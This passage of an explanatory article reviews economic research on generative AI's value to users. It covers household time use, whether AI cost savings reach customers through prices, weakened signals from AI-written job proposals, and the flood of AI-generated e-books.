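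The total has grown more slowly since March. The online tracker that accompanies the paper, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% from a year earlier but only 6% from March. The average value per user fell slightly over those four months, so all of the recent growth came from new users.

### How far can the $172 billion be trusted?

Nobody in the survey had to give up AI or received the money, and people may answer differently when nothing is at stake. Someone who refuses a hypothetical $200 might well accept it in cash. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that it probably affects each survey equally, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level. People who take paid online surveys may also be keener on AI than other users.

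The mean depends heavily on the few people who value AI most. In the fitted curve, the share of users who refuse an offer of p dollars is 1 / (1 + (p/m)ᵇ), where m is the median and b measures how fast refusals fall as the offer rises. The published mean and median imply that b is about 0.41. At that value, about 17% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did, so the curve may exaggerate the highest valuations. The $500 limit understates them, because some people would want much more. The median avoids both problems but is also imprecise. The paper gives the 2025 figure as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.

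The method also leaves out harm to others. It doesn't subtract the loss to people who find fewer public answers on Stack Overflow, and it counts any advantage over rivals, such as the one from the cover-letter tool, as a gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they leave out such side effects, good and bad, along with addiction and the loss of expertise. The $172 billion therefore estimates what users would want in return for giving up their own access, and AI's net benefit to the public could be much smaller or larger.

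### Do households gain free time?

Researchers can check what people say about AI against what they do after they start using it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses web browsing records from home computers in over 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. It sorts websites into leisure, such as games and video, and productive use, such as education and job search. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent much more time on leisure sites and about as much as before on productive ones.

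People used ChatGPT mostly for chores and study. In the half-hours when they used it, 80% of their browsing time went to productive sites. Blank and colleagues conclude that AI lets households finish such tasks faster and spend the saved time on leisure. They estimate, using a model of how people divide their time, that adopters get 76% to 176% more done per hour of productive browsing. Workplace experiments have usually found gains of 25% to 56%. Blank and colleagues think the gain may be larger at home because people are often beginners at the tasks they do there.

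The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Households that choose to use ChatGPT may differ from others, so the study predicted adoption from how closely a household's 2021 browsing matched what ChatGPT can do. Households with a match one standard deviation closer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. The method attributes the whole 4% to the extra 2.5% of households, which implies that adopters' leisure browsing more than quadrupled, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11% rise to an 18-fold rise. If the closer match raised leisure browsing in any other way, even slightly, the estimate is far too high. The finding that productive time did not change is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of almost two-thirds to nearly a tripling.

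The data also do not show where the extra leisure time came from. Adopters' total browsing time rose too, so they did not simply replace work with leisure on the same computer. They may have spent less time on their phones, which the study does not cover, or slept less.

Higher-income and younger households get more of whatever benefit generative AI brings. By the end of 2024, about 20% of high-income households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, compared with 13% of low-income ones. The figures were 24% for households headed by younger people and 11% for those headed by older people. Both gaps had widened over the previous year.

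### When do a firm's savings reach its customers?

If a firm's prices are close to its costs, the price cut that its customers get from AI is roughly:

price cut = share passed on × (affected work as a share of costs × time saved − AI's share of costs)

Suppose translators' pay is 60% of a translation agency's costs, AI saves 30% of their time, and the software adds 3% to costs. The agency's costs fall by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.03 = 15%. If it passes on two-thirds of that, a $100 translation costs $90. At a phone company, call-centre wages might be 3% of costs. If AI saves 15% of the staff's time, costs fall by less than half a percent, and a customer with a $50 monthly bill saves at most 23 cents. People rarely pay for customer service separately, so even a large improvement in call centres would barely lower prices.

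How much of a cost saving reaches consumers depends on competition. If every translation agency buys the same software and clients can easily compare quotes, the agencies undercut one another until most of the saving has gone to the clients. If only one agency has the software, it needs to charge only slightly less than its rivals. Even a monopolist usually lowers its price somewhat, because cheaper production makes extra sales more profitable. In the textbook case of a straight-line demand curve, it passes on half of any saving on each additional job. Savings on fixed costs, such as the wages of staff who prepare the annual accounts, need not affect the price.

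Fixed-price contracts delay the benefit. If clients sign three-year contracts and a third renew each year, a 10% price cut lowers the average price by only 3.3% in the first year. A client that pays per worker, like the bank in the example of the Indian software testers, can benefit sooner.

Competition may be weakest in the early years of AI adoption. In the general-equilibrium model of *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), large firms adopt AI first and gain market share, because they can best afford the fixed cost. Once AI is common, new and smaller adopters enter and take back some of that share. If this is right, customers could eventually get more of the savings than they do now. A paper by the economist Jose Carreño, reported in Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*, suggests that generative AI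 is already helping people start competing businesses.

Firms can also use AI to set prices. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) finds that larger and more productive firms are more likely to do this, and that firms that adopt AI pricing then grow faster and become more profitable. Their higher profits suggest that firms keep part of the gain, but don't prove that customers pay more. Some of the saving from AI may go to its suppliers instead. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), a dominant supplier charges a fee for each use of its AI. This raises the cost of serving each additional customer, so firms that buy the AI have less reason to cut prices.

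### Have prices fallen?

Few researchers have measured whether savings from AI reach customers. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by Fruits and Stout (2026), reports that AI saves workers from 15% to over 50% of the time on tasks in customer support, software, law and translation. There is very little evidence on what clients of law firms, software companies or translation agencies now pay, or on whether they get better work for the same money.

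The closest evidence comes from online marketplaces. The estimated fall in budgets for freelance writing and translation is too imprecise to rule out that budgets stayed the same. On a marketplace for creative work, *The Impact of Generative AI on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found that the average price fell while the number of orders and total revenue rose. Most of the new orders were cheap personal ones rather than expensive commercial ones, which would lower the average even if nobody paid less for the same thing. If a site sells ten $200 commercial illustrations and then adds ten $20 portraits, its average price drops from $200 to $110. The people who buy the portraits still gain, since many would otherwise have bought nothing.

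Industry-level studies conflict on whether AI slows or speeds up price increases. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses US national accounts for 61 industries. In 2022 and 2023, prices rose by about 2.3% a year in the industries that used AI most and 5.6% in the others. After adjusting for earlier differences, the paper estimates that prices in AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly. But *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) finds that producer prices rose by 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year more in sectors whose tasks are more exposed to AI. Abo-Zaid attributes this to the cost of introducing AI, and also cites a study of European industries in which prices rose more slowly where firms used more AI.

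Generative AI is unlikely to explain most of the gap that Highfill and Samuels found. According to the figures that Meng and Chen used, AI saved US workers 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. If labour is 60% of costs, AI were free and firms passed on all the savings, average prices would be only 0.8% to 1.3% lower in total. A gap of 2 percentage points a year adds up to 4 points by the end of 2023, 13 months after ChatGPT's release. To explain that gap, generative AI would have had to save AI-intensive industries several times the later national average almost immediately. Older kinds of AI may have contributed, but so may the general surge in inflation, in which energy and goods prices jumped before those of many services. The same sequence could make exposed sectors look inflationary in Abo-Zaid's longer period.

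Highfill and Samuels say their results do not establish causes. Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026) adds that war and the crackdown on immigration make AI's effect on prices even harder to isolate. A convincing study would follow the price of one well-defined service, such as translating a standard contract, at agencies that adopted AI at different times.

### Job applicants whose careful letters no longer stand out

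People who never use a chatbot can already lose from AI. They may pay more for electricity or a phone, or a free website they relied on may close because it lost its visitors. They can also lose when AI makes it easy for others to imitate something that used to take effort.

Employers used to be able to learn something about an applicant from a cover letter tailored to the job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied short coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for jobs with a written proposal and a price. Before chatbots were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who put more effort into their proposals were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Once workers could produce tailored proposals with AI,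 employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted good work.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of this market from the data before chatbots, and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information at all:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
| Workers' total benefit from the market | −4% |
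| Employers' total benefit | up by less than 1% |

When employers can't tell which workers are better, they put more weight on price, which hurts able workers because they tend to ask for more money. Employers get worse work on average but pay less for it, so they are about as well off as before. In the model, workers lose overall despite the time they save by not writing proposals.

The effects on Freelancer.com were milder, at least at first. *Signaling in the Age of AI* covers the five months after the site launched its own AI cover-letter tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, so careful writers lost some of their advantage even if they had not used AI. Some of those letters may have been written with ChatGPT, however. The researchers found no change in total hires or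 pay.

Employers seem to have adapted by relying more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the platform. The link between these scores and replies grew 22% stronger. This protects established freelancers but makes it harder for newcomers, who have no past work to show. Reputation may also be a poor replacement for proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal.

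Both studies are about short online jobs, for which employers rarely hold long interviews. Companies hiring permanent staff can test or meet applicants, but this costs more as the number of applications grows. LinkedIn reported a 45% increase in applications in the year to 2025. An applicant whose cover letter would once have been among the best five of fifty may now not get an interview.

### Many more books, but no better bestsellers

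Buyers face a similar problem when AI makes products cheap to create. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied the ten million e-books that appeared on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon disputes that growth but would not share its own figures, according to a press report quoted by FlowingData (2026). In a sample of over 50,000 books, software detected AI text in almost none of the 2022 releases and more than 60% of those from late 2025.

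The AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. The researchers use ratings as a measure of how many people read a book. Most of this difference arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than they would have been without the extra releases. Below the top 200, readers had more moderately popular books to choose from.

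Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised the consumer surplus from new books by 0.4% in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3% to 10% under other assumptions about how similar books are to one another. In the abstract of the latest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they call the gain only modest.

Their calculation compares all the books on offer with the same list minus the AI books. It could not have shown a loss, because it assumes that searching a longer list takes no time or effort, so extra books can never make readers worse off. Suppose a reader gets $5 of value from a book beyond its price. A 7% gain is then 35 cents, and if the reader's time is worth $15 an hour, an extra minute and a half of searching cancels it. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) includes this burden in a theoretical model,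 where a buyer's benefit falls as the amount of AI content grows. In that model, if buyers dislike the clutter enough, cheaper AI production leaves society worse off even though prices fall. Nobody has measured how much longer readers now spend choosing a book.

Star ratings help buyers identify AI books, which score about 0.2 stars lower on average. Labels would help more, but although Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text, it does not pass this information on to buyers. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published. None disclosed to readers whether it contained AI text. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12% of sales, and their share of sales had reached about 20% by mid-2026. Some readers must like these books, but others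 may have bought ones they would have avoided had they known about the AI text.

Authors who did not use AI also earned less. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books' sales up to 90 days after publication, so that older books had no advantage. Between 2023 and 2025, revenue per book without AI text fell in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue rose by 35%. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from the others, but shifts in taste between genres could also explain it. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT have published more since 2024, so falling revenue has not yet driven them out. If it eventually does, readers will lose the books those authors would have written, and the current estimates don't include that loss.

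Buyers of stock images seem to have done better than readers. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI raised the quality and variety of the images people bought, while human creators produced fewer. This may be partly because buyers can judge a picture at a glance but have to read part of a novel to judge its quality.
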